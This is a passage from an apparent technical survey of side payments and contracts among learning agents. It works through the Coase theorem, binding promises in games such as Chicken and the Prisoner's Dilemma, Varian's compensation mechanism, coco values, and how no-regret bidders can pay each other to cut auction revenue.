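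Lupu and Precup point out that a gift is zero-sum only if the giver and recipient value it equally. If 1 unit taken from the payer is worth 3 to the recipient, the pair is better off by 2, even though the amounts recorded in the program cancel. If it is worth only half a unit, the pair is worse off by half a unit. Whether the payer's loss covers the recipient's gain therefore depends on the exchange rate between their rewards, which most studies set to 1 without discussion.

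Researchers can avoid comparing one agent's reward with another's by checking whether each agent is better off with payments than without them. If every agent gains, the result holds whatever units the rewards are in. But the test is inconclusive when one agent gains and another loses, which is the case in which people disagree about welfare.

### When is a transfer real income?

In the auctions that Kolumbus and colleagues have in mind, learning agents bid on behalf of people or companies, who can spend the money they receive as payments. Their opening example is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection gives each player 1/3. Player 1 can defect and pay player 2 slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, which changes their payoffs from 2 and 0 to about 5/3 and slightly over 1/3.

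Leaving out the payment makes player 2 appear to lose everything it had under mutual defection, when it actually ends up slightly better off. The total is 2 either way, but we can see why player 2 accepts the arrangement only if we count the payment. When transfers stand for money, they clearly belong in each player's income.

This doesn't justify adding unfunded payments to the group's total. Lupu and Precup compare their fixed budget to a government grant that encourages a company to adopt green technology. Taxpayers fund such grants, and a payment looks free only when the total leaves out whoever funds it.

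A training signal such as an incentive in LIO is different, because the recipient can't keep it and has no use for it once training ends. If the system's purpose is to gather apples, a study should count the apples. Lupu and Precup suggest that agents might even learn without any environment rewards, purely from what they give each other. Environmental welfare would then always be zero, while altered rewards could be as high as the payment rules allowed.

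If payments count toward group welfare, two agents should ideally ignore the orchard and send each other free tokens for the whole episode. Few people who build such systems would call that a success, and a designer could produce the same gain by adding a constant to every reward. One can still consistently argue for counting payments, because reward is all a reinforcement-learning agent pursues, so an agent that receives more of it from any source is better off by its own standard. On this view, leaving payments out replaces the agents' goals with the designer's.

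Environmental welfare is therefore the better measure of the group's total in both cases, as long as the sum includes everyone whose reward or money is affected. Altered rewards are useful for judging how individuals fare if the transfers stand for something the recipients can keep. They also help explain behaviour in every case, because the agents learn from them.

### What a study should report

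- Environmental welfare, with a note on whether it is per agent, per step or per episode.
- The total that recipients received and the total that payers lost, as separate figures.
- Each agent's environment reward and altered reward, next to what it earned without payments.
- Environmental welfare and each agent's net payments over the whole of training, as well as at the end.
- Any cost of monitoring and enforcement, and any loss to people or agents outside the group.
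- What a unit of reward stands for, and whether the conclusion changes if some agents' rewards have more weight.

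## If every agent may offer payments, does the group reach its best outcome?

In economics, the Coase theorem, which goes back to Ronald Coase's article "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), supports the idea that a group will reach its best outcome if its members can pay one another. According to the theorem, if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will trade until they reach the outcome with the highest total payoff, whoever held the rights at the start. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) describes sixty years of controversy over what the theorem means and works out a version that is valid as economic logic.

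*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the theorem with two firms on a river. Each unit the upstream firm produces causes pollution that harms the downstream firm by a fixed amount. Suppose each unit sells for 10, producing *q* units costs *q*²/2, and the harm per unit is 4.

| Upstream output | Upstream profit | Harm downstream | Profit minus harm |
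|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |

Without payments, the upstream firm produces 10 units. Cutting output to 6 reduces its profit by 8 and saves the downstream firm 16, so any payment between 8 and 16 from the downstream firm leaves both better off. If the downstream firm has a right to clean water instead, the upstream firm must buy permission to produce. It will buy permission for 6 units, at a price between 24 and 42, because a seventh unit would add 3.5 to its profit and 4 to the harm. Output is 6 whichever firm holds the right, but who pays changes.

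The theorem can fail in real bargaining. Scheid and colleagues cite a study of Danish farmers, who hold the rights, and waterworks, which can pay them to pollute less. The study found that the theorem failed there and attributed this to transaction costs, imperfect information and behaviour that didn't maximise profit.

### Promises that make the group worse off

The group may not reach its best outcome, even with free contracts and complete information. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, add a stage before an ordinary game. In this stage, all players simultaneously make binding promises to pay one another, which they all see before playing. Each promise can be for any amount and can depend on what everyone later does, and the recipient can't refuse it. Jackson and Wilkie find that these promises don't always lead to an efficient outcome, and they give examples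 from public goods, commons and competition between firms.

Geffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lopsided version of Chicken, with A's payoff first:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total is 3, when A swerves and B goes straight. This is already a Nash equilibrium, so the players don't need payments to sustain it. But A gets only 1 there, and would get 2 if A went straight and B swerved. Suppose A promises to pay B 20 if A swerves and B goes straight. Their payoffs in that case become −19 and 22, so A now does better by going straight whatever B does. B can see this, so it swerves. A gets 2 without having to pay the 20, B gets 0 instead of 2, and the total falls to 2.

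B can do the same by promising A 20 if A goes straight and B swerves. If both make these promises, going straight becomes dominant for both, so they crash, for a total payoff of −20.

B can't protect itself by making a promise of its own, because with two players, each can cancel the other's promises. A can promise to pay back whatever B promises to pay it in each outcome, and then add its own promise of 20. Each player can therefore secure 2 in reply to any definite promise by the other. Their payoffs never total more than 3, so they can't both get 2, and at least one always wants to change its promise. In any equilibrium, at least one player would have to choose its promises at random.

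The same reasoning shows whether promises can sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the usual payoffs from −3 to 0, A could promise B slightly more than 1 for cooperating and then defect. A would get slightly less than the −1 from mutual cooperation, so mutual promises of 1 can last. If the lone defector's payoff is 0.5 instead of 0, A can promise 1.1 for B's cooperation and defect, which gives A 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6 and B −3 + 1.1 = −1.9. A prefers this to −1, although the total drops from −2 to −2.5. B has the same option, so no pair of definite promises can sustain mutual cooperation.

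The change made greed stronger than fear. An agent now gains 1.5 by exploiting a cooperator but still loses only 1 by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. In a symmetric two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, definite promises can sustain mutual cooperation only if that gain is no larger than that loss.

### A third player makes promises stick

Suppose a third agent, C, watches the game of Chicken. C has no move of its own, but it can make and receive promises. B promises to pay 100 to A and 100 to C if B swerves. A now expects B to go straight, so A does best by swerving, which gives the group its best total of 3.

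A can no longer undo the promise without a loss. If A goes straight, B gets −10 by also going straight and −200 by swerving. A would have to offer B more than 190 to make it swerve, but would receive only 100 of B's payments. C would lose in the same way if it tried to make B swerve. With two players, the only recipient would receive the whole payment, so it could refund it all without loss.

However, A could instead have promised each of the others 100 if A swerved. Then A goes straight, B swerves, and the group's total stays at 2. With more players, both good and bad outcomes can last, and which one the group gets depends on who makes such a promise.

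### What the right to refuse adds

These results are consistent with the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues that, with a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the sum of the agents' returns. In that theorem, one agent proposes the contract and every other agent can refuse it. Under those rules, B would refuse A's promise of 20, and the two would play the original game. The proposer also keeps everything above what the others would get by refusing, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible. When everyone can make promises and nobody can refuse them, each player gains by changing what the others do, even if the total shrinks.

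Being able to refuse a promise matters even when promises lead to the highest total. In another of Geffner and colleagues' games, two players can each stay or move. If both stay, each gets 0. If both move, A gets 10 and B gets −3. Otherwise each gets −2. Suppose A promises B 2.1 if both stay and 1.1 if both move. Moving is now better for A whatever B does, so B does best by moving too, which gives it −1.9 instead of −2. The total is 7, the highest possible, but B has gone from 0 before the promise to −1.9.

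Geffner and colleagues consider adding a vote after players make their promises, in which any player can cancel all of them. The players can then reach any division of the highest total that leaves each of them better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. For example, A promises 6 if both move, which gives A 4 and B 3, and both players would cancel any other set of promises and stay. The vote gives the players a good equilibrium, but bad ones may also remain, whereas the single-proposer theorem rules them out.

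They doubt that players could usually cancel one another's binding promises, so they also propose making promises in small steps. In each round, players may add promises to pay one another or to destroy some of their own reward, up to a fixed cap. The next round takes place only if everyone agrees to continue. If anyone stops the process, the promises made so far remain in force.

With a cap of 1, A can promise B another unit in each of six rounds for moving together:

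(10, −3) → (9, −2) → (8, −1) → (7, 0) → (6, 1) → (5, 2) → (4, 3)

If either player departs from this plan, the other ends the process and stays, and both get 0. The cap makes this threat credible because a player that leaves the staying equilibrium loses 2, and no single round of promises is large enough to offset that loss.

Geffner and colleagues prove that small enough steps can produce any division of the highest total that makes every player strictly better off than in the starting equilibrium, provided that equilibrium is robust to small changes in the payoffs. They give an example where it isn't robust because one player gets 5 from either of two actions. That player can break the tie by promising to destroy a tiny amount of its own reward, which makes the second action dominant. It then gets at least 9, while its partner drops from 5 to 2.

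The result shows that a good equilibrium exists, but learning agents might not find it. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a default, such as an equal split of the gain, so players don't have to agree on one of many divisions. They also point out that any player can stop after the first small promises, which keeps bad equilibria close to those of the original game.

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, players make binding offers simultaneously. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that, in two-player games, efficient outcomes of a certain type survive more often if the players take turns making these offers.

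### When a second agent may propose

Christoffersen and colleagues show that their theorem still holds if the same agent proposes new contracts throughout the game. They argue in an appendix that it fails once a second agent may also propose. A proposer has to give every other agent at least what that agent would get by refusing. An agent that expects a later offer can therefore gain by acting now to increase what it would get if it refused, even if this harms the group.

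For example, suppose A and B share an orchard for two days, and B can propose a contract on the second day. On the first day, A can pick 3 apples or spend the day fencing off the best trees. Under a contract, they can pick 10 apples together on the second day, with or without the fence. If A refuses the contract, it gets 2 apples without the fence and 6 with it. B offers A exactly what A would get by refusing and keeps the rest.

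| A's choice on day 1 | A, day 1 | A, day 2 | B, day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick apples | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Build the fence | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

A builds the fence, because 6 is more than 3 + 2. The fence only improves A's position in the next day's bargaining. It doesn't help anyone pick apples, and the group loses 3 apples.

This loss would disappear if, on the first day, A could propose a contract that covered the fence. B would gain 4 if A didn't build it, while A would lose only 1, so A could charge B for leaving the orchard open. The danger is therefore greatest when contracts leave out important actions or limit how much one agent can pay another. The contracts in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, such as a price per piece of waste cleaned, do both.

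The appendix's example is less convincing. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the first agent keeps the right to propose only while it cooperates and its partner defects. It therefore proposes a contract that prolongs this outcome, which gives the pair a total of −3 per round, to stop its partner from becoming the proposer. With a discount factor of 0.4 (the example only works below 0.5), this contract is worth −3 to the first agent over the whole game. But the first agent could instead charge its partner 1 for a single round of mutual cooperation. It would then get 0 in that round and −2 in every later round, for a discounted total of about −1.3. Its partner would do equally well under either contract. This offer seems to be missing from the analysis, so the example doesn't show that having two proposers is a problem when contracts are unrestricted.

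Christoffersen and colleagues conclude that if agents share the right to propose so that the gain is divided more fairly, the group risks missing its best total. This risk arises when agents propose at different times in a game, not when a single proposer is drawn at random before play.

### Who pays when everyone benefits?

Bargaining gets harder when several agents would benefit from the same payment, because each would like the others to fund it. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997, journal version 2000), Dixit and Olson argue that earlier accounts of the theorem overlooked a voluntary choice agents make before they bargain, which is whether to take part at all. Only those that take part share the cost.

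Suppose three agents live beside a river. Cleaning it costs 4 in total, and a clean river is worth 3 to each of them. Those that join the agreement clean the river if its combined value to them exceeds the cost, which they split equally.

| Agents that join | River | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Clean | 1.67 | – | 5 |
| Two | Clean | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| One | Dirty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
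| None | Dirty | – | 0 | 0 |

If all three join, each would rather leave, since it gets 3 as an outsider and 1.67 as a member. If exactly two join, neither wants to leave, because a single member wouldn't clean the river. This equilibrium gives the best total, but the outsider gets three times as much as a member, and all three agents want to be the outsider.

Identical agents may have no way of deciding who that will be. Suppose each joins with probability *q*. An agent that joins gets 1 if one of the others joins and 5/3 if both do, while an agent that stays out gets 3 if both others join. The agents are indifferent when

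$$2q(1-q) + \tfrac{5}{3}q^2 = 3q^2$$

which gives *q* = 0.6. At least two agents then join about 65% of the time, so the river stays dirty in more than a third of cases. The average total is 3.24 instead of 5, although every agreement the members reach is efficient for them.

An agent has less reason to stay out if the others wouldn't act without it. If cleaning cost 7, two agents would leave the river dirty, because together they would get only 6 from cleaning it. With all three as members, each would get 0.67, and none would gain by leaving.

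In Dixit and Olson's public-goods model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient equilibrium.

*Confining the Coase Theorem* (Paltseva and Ellingsen) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of how people negotiate contracts. With two players, every equilibrium that meets the paper's consistency requirement is efficient, even if players can choose not to negotiate. In some situations with more than two players who can make that choice, all such equilibria are inefficient.

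A group can still miss its best outcome when it can exclude outsiders. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, study club goods, which members can deny to everyone else. They give examples in which the only equilibrium outcome is inefficient under several kinds of bargaining, because some agents gain by staying out at first and negotiating access later. Suppose an orchard costs 5 to plant and is worth 3 to each of three agents. If all three plant it, each gets (9 − 5)/3 = 1.33. If one agent waits until the other two have planted it, that agent only has to bargain over entry. It gets 1.5 if it splits its benefit of 3 equally with the owners.

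The single-proposer theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that one refusal cancels the contract for everyone. An agent can't stay out and still benefit, so every agent is necessary, as in the example where the river costs 7 to clean. This requires an environment that includes every beneficiary in the negotiation and prevents the others from signing without an agent that refuses. Agents on an open network could make a smaller agreement that leaves that agent out.

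The experiments with learning agents provide little evidence about this kind of free-riding. In Christoffersen and colleagues' version of Cleanup, the researchers' rule already split the payment among the agents. Yang and colleagues' version had only two agents, so nobody else could pay in place of the one picking apples.

### Prices that neither side sets for itself

Hal Varian's compensation mechanism of 1994 lets every party influence the payments without letting any party set its own price. In the case of the two firms, each first names a price per unit of output. The upstream firm then decides how much to produce. It pays the price that the downstream firm named, and the downstream firm receives the price that the upstream firm named. The upstream firm also pays a penalty if the two prices differ. If $p_D$ is the price named downstream and $p_U$ the price named upstream, the payoffs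 from producing *q* units are

$$\text{upstream: } 10q - \tfrac{q^2}{2} - p_D\, q - (p_U - p_D)^2 \qquad\quad \text{downstream: } (p_U - 4)\, q$$

The upstream firm's own price affects its payoff only through the penalty, so it names the price it expects the downstream firm to name. The downstream firm's price affects its own payoff only by changing how much the upstream firm produces. If $p_U$ is 5, the downstream firm gains 1 on each unit, so it names a very low price to encourage production. If $p_U$ is 3, it loses 1 on each unit, so it names a high price. The two prices can be equal only at 4, the harm each unit does. The upstream firm then produces 10 − 4 = 6 units, the efficient amount, and pays 24.

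A regulator could run this mechanism without knowing the harm, but the firms must know each other's payoffs and expect each other to reason this way, which is a demanding assumption for learning agents. At the equilibrium in this example, the downstream firm's payoff is zero whatever price it names, so trial and error would not teach it to name 4. The payments are also fully funded only once the prices agree.

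Geffner and colleagues group Varian's work with matching schemes for public goods, and note that these allow much narrower contracts than free side payments do. A typical scheme makes payments proportional to one kind of action. This rules out promises such as A's offer of 20 in Chicken, but someone must know in advance which action to price.

### Splitting the total by a formula

Agents could also skip the negotiation and divide the highest total by a fixed rule. The coco value (short for "cooperative/competitive") does this for two players who can make binding agreements and side payments. Player A's share is

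$$\text{coco}_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\mathbf{a}}\,\big[u_A(\mathbf{a}) + u_B(\mathbf{a})\big] \;+\; \text{value of the zero-sum game with payoff } \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u_A - u_B)$$

The first part gives each player half of the best total. The second part adjusts the split according to which player could outdo the other if they competed.

In the lopsided game of Chicken, half of the best total is 1.5. Half the difference between A's payoff and B's is 0 if both swerve, −0.5 if only A swerves, 1 if only B swerves and 0 if they crash. A can keep this number from falling below 0 by going straight, and B can keep it from rising above 0 in the same way. The second part is therefore 0, and each player gets 1.5. This happens when A swerves, B goes straight, and B pays A 0.5.

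In *Coco-Q*, Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013) extend the coco value to games with many states. They show that agents can learn it with a simple variant of Q-learning that uses the coco value in place of the usual estimate of the next state's value, and they prove that this variant converges. This is an advantage over Nash-Q, which tries to learn a Nash equilibrium of such games and converges only under very special conditions, according to *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023).

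The same paper notes that Coco-Q covers the two-player case of a more general solution, the Harsanyi–Shapley value. This value measures each player's strategic importance and sets side payments that make cooperation rational. The paper proposes two ways to extend it to games with many states, and a form of Q-learning can compute one of them. The paper tests the approach on grid games with three or more players.

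Both methods assume that the agents have already accepted the formula and will carry out the agreement. They also need each agent's rewards to be visible and comparable. Neither accounts for why an agent that can make its own promises would accept the result. In Chicken, for example, A gets 1.5 from the coco value, but if B makes no promise of its own, A can get 2 by promising to pay 20.

### Bargaining while both sides are learning

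Scheid and colleagues ask whether the Coase theorem still holds if the firms have to learn their own payoffs. Two players choose from the same *K* actions in each of *T* rounds. The upstream player's average reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's depends on both actions.

Scheid and colleagues measure success by regret, the gap between what a player earned and what it could have earned by choosing well from the start. They say a player has no regret if this gap per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, and they call such players rational in hindsight.

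Without payments, an upstream player using a no-regret algorithm settles on the action that is best for itself. If that action isn't best for the pair, the pair keeps losing a roughly constant amount per round, however well the downstream player learns.

They then allow the downstream player to offer a payment for one action in each round. The smallest payment that makes the upstream player willing to take action *a* is

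$$\tau_a^* = \max_{a'} v^{\text{up}}(a') - v^{\text{up}}(a)$$

where $v^{\text{up}}(a)$ is the upstream player's average reward from that action. This is exactly what the upstream player gives up. In the example of the two firms, it is 50 − 42 = 8 for cutting output to 6. A downstream player that pays this amount bears the whole cost of the change and keeps the whole benefit, so the action it wants to buy is the one that is best for the pair. Scheid and colleagues prove that the group's regret is never larger than the two players' regrets added together. If both learn well for themselves, the group therefore approaches its best total.

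The downstream player still has to find the right payments. The paper's algorithm, BELGIC, does this in two phases:

1. **Find the prices.** For each action, the downstream player offers the same payment for a long block of rounds and counts how often the upstream player takes the action. If it usually does, the next offer is lower, and if it usually doesn't, the next offer is higher. Each block roughly halves the range in which the right price can lie.

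2. **Choose what to buy.** The downstream player adds a small margin to each price, so that the upstream player almost always accepts. It then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find the best combination of an action to buy and an action of its own, with the price subtracted from its reward.

In simulations with ten actions and 5 million rounds, action 5 was best for the upstream firm alone and action 8 was best for the pair. Scheid and colleagues report that BELGIC moved play towards action 8, the social optimum, as the theory predicts.

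The guarantee applies to very long games. With the paper's settings for its main bound, finding the prices of ten actions could take about 6.3 million rounds, which is longer than the whole simulation. The upstream player must also learn reliably within every block, and the downstream player must know roughly how fast the upstream player learns. A more calculating upstream player could reject adequate payments during the first phase to drive up the price, but the paper's assumption about how that player learns excludes this behavior.

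In this model, only one player can pay and only the other causes harm, so the conflict between rival promises in Jackson and Wilkie's model can't arise. Scheid and colleagues get the same result when the other side holds the rights, as the Coase theorem predicts, but they leave games with more than two players as an open question. With two firms downstream, each would have a reason to let the other spend those millions of rounds finding the prices.

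## Who gains and who loses when learning agents pay each other?

When only the downstream firm could pay, the action that was best for it to buy also benefited the pair. Kolumbus and colleagues study a more open market, where any user can have their learning agent pay the others. They ask when self-interested users would want to make these payments and who ends up better off.

### Learning without regret

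The agents in this model, like Scheid and colleagues' firms, are no-regret learners. Their regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the other agents do. Kolumbus and colleagues measure regret after *T* rounds against the single action that would have earned the agent the most:

$$\text{Regret}_i = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a, \mathbf{a}^t_{-i}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(\mathbf{a}^t)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^t$ is the joint action in round *t* and $\mathbf{a}^t_{-i}$ is what the other agents did.

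Suppose an agent cooperates in 400 of 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0. Defecting would have earned it 1 more in each of those rounds, so its regret is 400, or 0.4 per round. A no-regret agent's average regret per round must approach zero over time, so it ends up defecting almost all the time. Multiplicative weights, a simple no-regret algorithm, keeps a weight for each action, raises the weights of actions that earned more or would have earned more, and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights.

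The comparison holds the other agents' actions fixed, so it leaves out any favorable response that cooperating might have drawn from them. An agent with a dominant action will therefore learn to take it, which makes the agent easy to steer with payments.

### Users set the payments and agents learn

The game has two levels. First, each user chooses a payment policy, which lists how much their agent pays each of the other agents after every possible joint action, up to a large cap. The agents then play for many rounds, and each learns from its own payoff plus the payments it receives, minus the payments it makes. Users care only about their long-run average payoff. The payer funds every payment, and the recipient can't refuse it.

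Jackson and Wilkie's players also commit to payments that depend on what everyone does, but they can reason about each other's promises, whereas the learning agents here find out by trial and error which actions earn reward.

A policy also changes how the user's own agent behaves, because the agent's payments reduce the reward it learns from. If an agent has to pay a huge sum whenever it takes a certain action, it learns to avoid that action, and the user then hardly ever has to pay. A user can therefore commit its own agent to a course of action while paying almost nothing.

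### The arithmetic of a one-sided payment

Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Paying to Do Better*, the first version of the paper, open with a lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Without payments, both agents learn to defect. If player 1's agent pays slightly more than 1/3 for cooperation, player 2's agent learns to cooperate while player 1's agent keeps defecting, and both users gain.

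Player 2 might try to bribe player 1's agent to cooperate instead. Player 1 can prevent this by having its agent pay the maximum whenever it cooperates, so that no bribe is worth its cost to player 2. Player 2 then does best by paying nothing and accepting the money. This is only an approximate equilibrium, because player 1 could always gain a tiny amount by slightly reducing the payment.

In this game, the group's total is highest when one agent defects and the other cooperates, at 2 compared with 4/3 for mutual cooperation. Whether the agents reach that total depends on who pays, because in a second equilibrium, where player 2 pays, the total is only 1.

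With the payoffs used so far, the one-sided outcome is no longer the best for the group. In the table, agent A pays 1.01 when agent B cooperates.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments, both defect | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| A pays B to cooperate, and defects | −1.01 | −1.99 | −3 |
| Both cooperate, no payments | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The one-sided payment raises the total by 1, to −3, and A keeps 0.99 of that gain. The total also stopped at −3 when a LIO agent trained alongside an ordinary learner. A contract raises the total to −2, and its proposer also takes almost the whole gain.

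A would lose by paying for mutual cooperation. Against a cooperator, B's agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating, so A would still have to pay slightly more than 1. A's own agent would get −1 from the game instead of 0, leaving A with a total just below −2. A user that acts alone therefore pays for the outcome in which its own agent defects. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation can last if both users make promises, as in Jackson and Wilkie's model.

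A one-sided payment benefits the payer whenever a lone defector and a lone cooperator together get more than two defectors do. Here the totals are −3 and −4, so A gains by paying. If a lone cooperator got −5, A would have to pay more than 3 and would end up below −3, so it would not pay.

Both users would rather be the payer. If each has its agent pay when the other agent cooperates, and also pay the maximum when it cooperates itself, both agents keep defecting and get −2. A user that gives way gains only 0.01, so neither has much reason to do so first.

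Even so, one-sided payments can limit the loss in total payoff. If we subtract a lone cooperator's payoff from every player's payoff, the totals in this game are 2 for mutual defection, 3 with the payment and 4 for mutual cooperation. Kolumbus and colleagues show that in symmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas measured this way, the best total is at most twice the total reached with payments. The ratio has no limit without payments, or with them if the players are unequal and the wrong one becomes the payer.

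### When is it unstable not to pay?

Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if no user would want to start paying when nobody else does, whichever no-regret algorithms the agents use. Many games are unstable, including any in which no-regret agents could settle on an outcome with a lower total payoff than the game's best pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

The medium-risk Stag Hunt is one of these games. Suppose both agents have learned to forage, for 1 each. A's user now has its agent pay B's agent 8 whenever A's agent forages. Foraging then earns A's agent −7, while hunting earns it −6 at worst, so hunting is dominant. Once A's agent always hunts, B's agent learns to hunt too. A's agent no longer forages, so it pays nothing, and both agents get 2. Wang and colleagues' gifts achieved this in about a fifth of runs. Unlike those gifts, this payment rule is a commitment that A's user imposes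 on its own agent, and any reward the agent loses during learning disappears from the long-run average.

If another agent could gain by deviating from the outcome a user wants, the user has to go on paying that agent not to. Let $W$ be the total payoff, $\mathbf{x}$ the outcome without payments and $\mathbf{y}$ the outcome that user *i* wants. The user gains from bringing about $\mathbf{y}$ only if

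$$W(\mathbf{y}) - W(\mathbf{x}) \;>\; \sum_{j \neq i} \Big[\max_{a} u_j(a, \mathbf{y}_{-j}) - u_j(\mathbf{x})\Big]$$

The left side is the group's improvement. The right side is what the user has to leave to the others, because each must get at least as much as it could by deviating from $\mathbf{y}$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation improves the total by 2, but B could get 0 by exploiting a cooperator, which is 2 more than it has now, so nothing is left for A. If A defects and B cooperates, the total improves by only 1, but A can keep the improvement because B can't do better than −2 against a defector.

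The fact that someone wants to pay doesn't mean that everybody benefits. Suppose two firms each produce 3, 4 or 6 units at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Without payments, both agents learn to produce 4 and earn 4 × 4 = 16. If firm A's agent has to pay firm B's a huge sum for producing anything but 6, it learns to produce 6, and B's agent learns that 3 is its best reply. A then earns 6 × 3 = 18 and B earns 3 × 3 = 9. A gains 2, B loses 7, and no money changes hands once the agents have learned. (The firms' customers benefit, because the price falls from 4 to 3.)

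B's user can undo this by promising to return whatever A's agent pays. A's agent then faces the original payoffs again and goes back to producing 4. Kolumbus and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with two players, neither user is worse off in any equilibrium of the payment game than without payments. The guarantee applies only once both users have responded to each other. Until firm B's user notices, the firm loses 7 per round.

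With three or more players, the guarantee fails altogether. A user can cancel payments it receives, but not payments between two other agents, even if those payments harm it.

### Bidders that pay to keep the price down

A seller in an auction is in an even weaker position, because it has no agent in the game and no payment policy. Suppose agents A and B bid in every round for the same kind of item, which is worth 10 to A and 6 to B.

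In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Neither bidder can do better than to bid its true value, and if both do, A wins and pays 6. (No-regret agents tend to settle on somewhat lower prices even without payments.)

A's user now sets two rules. If its agent bids anything other than 10, it pays B's agent a huge sum. If it bids 10 and B's agent bids zero, it pays B's agent 0.01. A's agent learns to bid 10. B's agent could win only by bidding more than 10 for an item worth 6, and the only losing bid that earns it anything is zero. It therefore bids zero, and A wins the item at a price of zero.

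This works because a high bid in a second-price auction is a threat that costs the bidder nothing. A's agent is prepared to pay up to 10, but the price depends on B's bid. B's user can't bribe A's agent to bid less, because the bribe would have to match the huge sum. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium, again to within a tiny amount, for any number of bidders as long as the two highest values differ. They don't claim it is the only one.

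The same threat would be expensive in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, so an agent committed to bidding 10 would pay 10. Kolumbus and colleagues consider no-regret algorithms that favour the actions with the best record so far, such as multiplicative weights. When agents use these algorithms and don't pay each other, A ends up winning at a price of about 6.

Suppose A's agent pays an amount η whenever B's agent bids zero. B's agent will often take the money, but it can't always do so in the long run. If it did, A's agent would learn to bid close to zero, and B's agent would then do better by outbidding it. Both agents therefore keep varying their bids between zero and 6 − η. B's agent never bids more than that, because winning would bring it less than η. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two values, the long-run payoffs are

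$$U_A = v_A - v_B + \frac{\eta\,(v_B - \eta)}{v_A}, \qquad U_B = \eta$$

A does best with η equal to half of B's value, which is 3 here. A then gets 4 + 0.9 = 4.9 and B gets 3. No bid is higher than 3, and the seller's average revenue is about 1.23.

| | A | B | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments (truthful bids in the second-price auction) | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Second-price auction with payments | 9.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 10 |
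| First-price auction with A's best payment | 4.9 | 3 | 1.23 | 9.13 |

The third row assumes that only A pays. With two bidders, every equilibrium of the payment game still leaves both bidders better off and the seller worse off than without payments. The seller's revenue doesn't fall to zero, though it can in the second-price auction.

Kolumbus and colleagues also simulated 100,000 first-price auctions with bidders that valued the item at 1 and 0.5. The bids and winning rates closely matched the theory. The researchers set A's payment to its best value, so the simulation tests how agents respond to a payment, not whether users would find that value.

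Economists already knew that a first-price auction has low-revenue outcomes consistent with no regret. But according to Kolumbus and colleagues, nobody in almost a decade had described a natural process that leads to them.

### Outsiders

In the first-price auction, the payments raise the two bidders' combined welfare from 4 to 7.9. If we include the seller, total welfare falls from 10 to 9.13, because B now wins about 22% of the auctions although A values the item more. Kolumbus and colleagues calculate that this loss is never more than about 9% of the full welfare. In the second-price auction, the payments move the seller's 6 to A, and total welfare doesn't change.

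Some people may not mind if an advertising platform earns less. The model holds the auction's rules fixed, but the seller could respond, for example by setting a minimum price. If that price were 5, A would still pay 5 in the second-price auction.

Customers often have no such defence. If the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma set prices for rival shops, cooperating means keeping prices high, and a contract that fines defectors 1.5 enforces a cartel. Reward shares would also weaken competition, because a shop that owns part of its rival's profit loses some of that income when it takes the rival's customers. The payoff table looks the same whether the agents are saving an orchard or overcharging the public, so none of the methods for sustaining cooperation distinguishes between these cases.

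### What the model leaves out

Users in this model know everyone's payoffs and choose their policies once, before play, with no chance to revise them. Kolumbus and colleagues analyse the equilibria of this choice but not how users would reach one. This omission matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both users want to be the payer.

The assumption that users know everyone's payoffs may be easier to relax than the others. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that an outsider who can observe no-regret agents, send them signals and pay them can learn their payoffs to any desired precision. The number of rounds needed grows only moderately with the size of the game. But their outsider isn't a rival with its own agent, and the agents' users don't try to mislead it.

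The auction policies also depend on what the other agents bid. In a sealed-bid auction, A's user would need a way to check that B's agent bid zero.

### Payments in real markets

The closest real example that Kolumbus and colleagues give comes from blockchains. On Ethereum, the operator chosen to add the next block of transactions can decide their order. Traders run bots that search the waiting transactions for profitable orderings, and they pay the operator to use them. In a "sandwich attack", for example, a bot buys just before somebody else's large purchase pushes up the price, then sells immediately afterwards. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a study by the European Union's financial markets regulator, finds that these profits come mostly from ordinary users, who often don't know about them. It also finds some benefits, since bots that trade on price differences between exchanges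 help close them.

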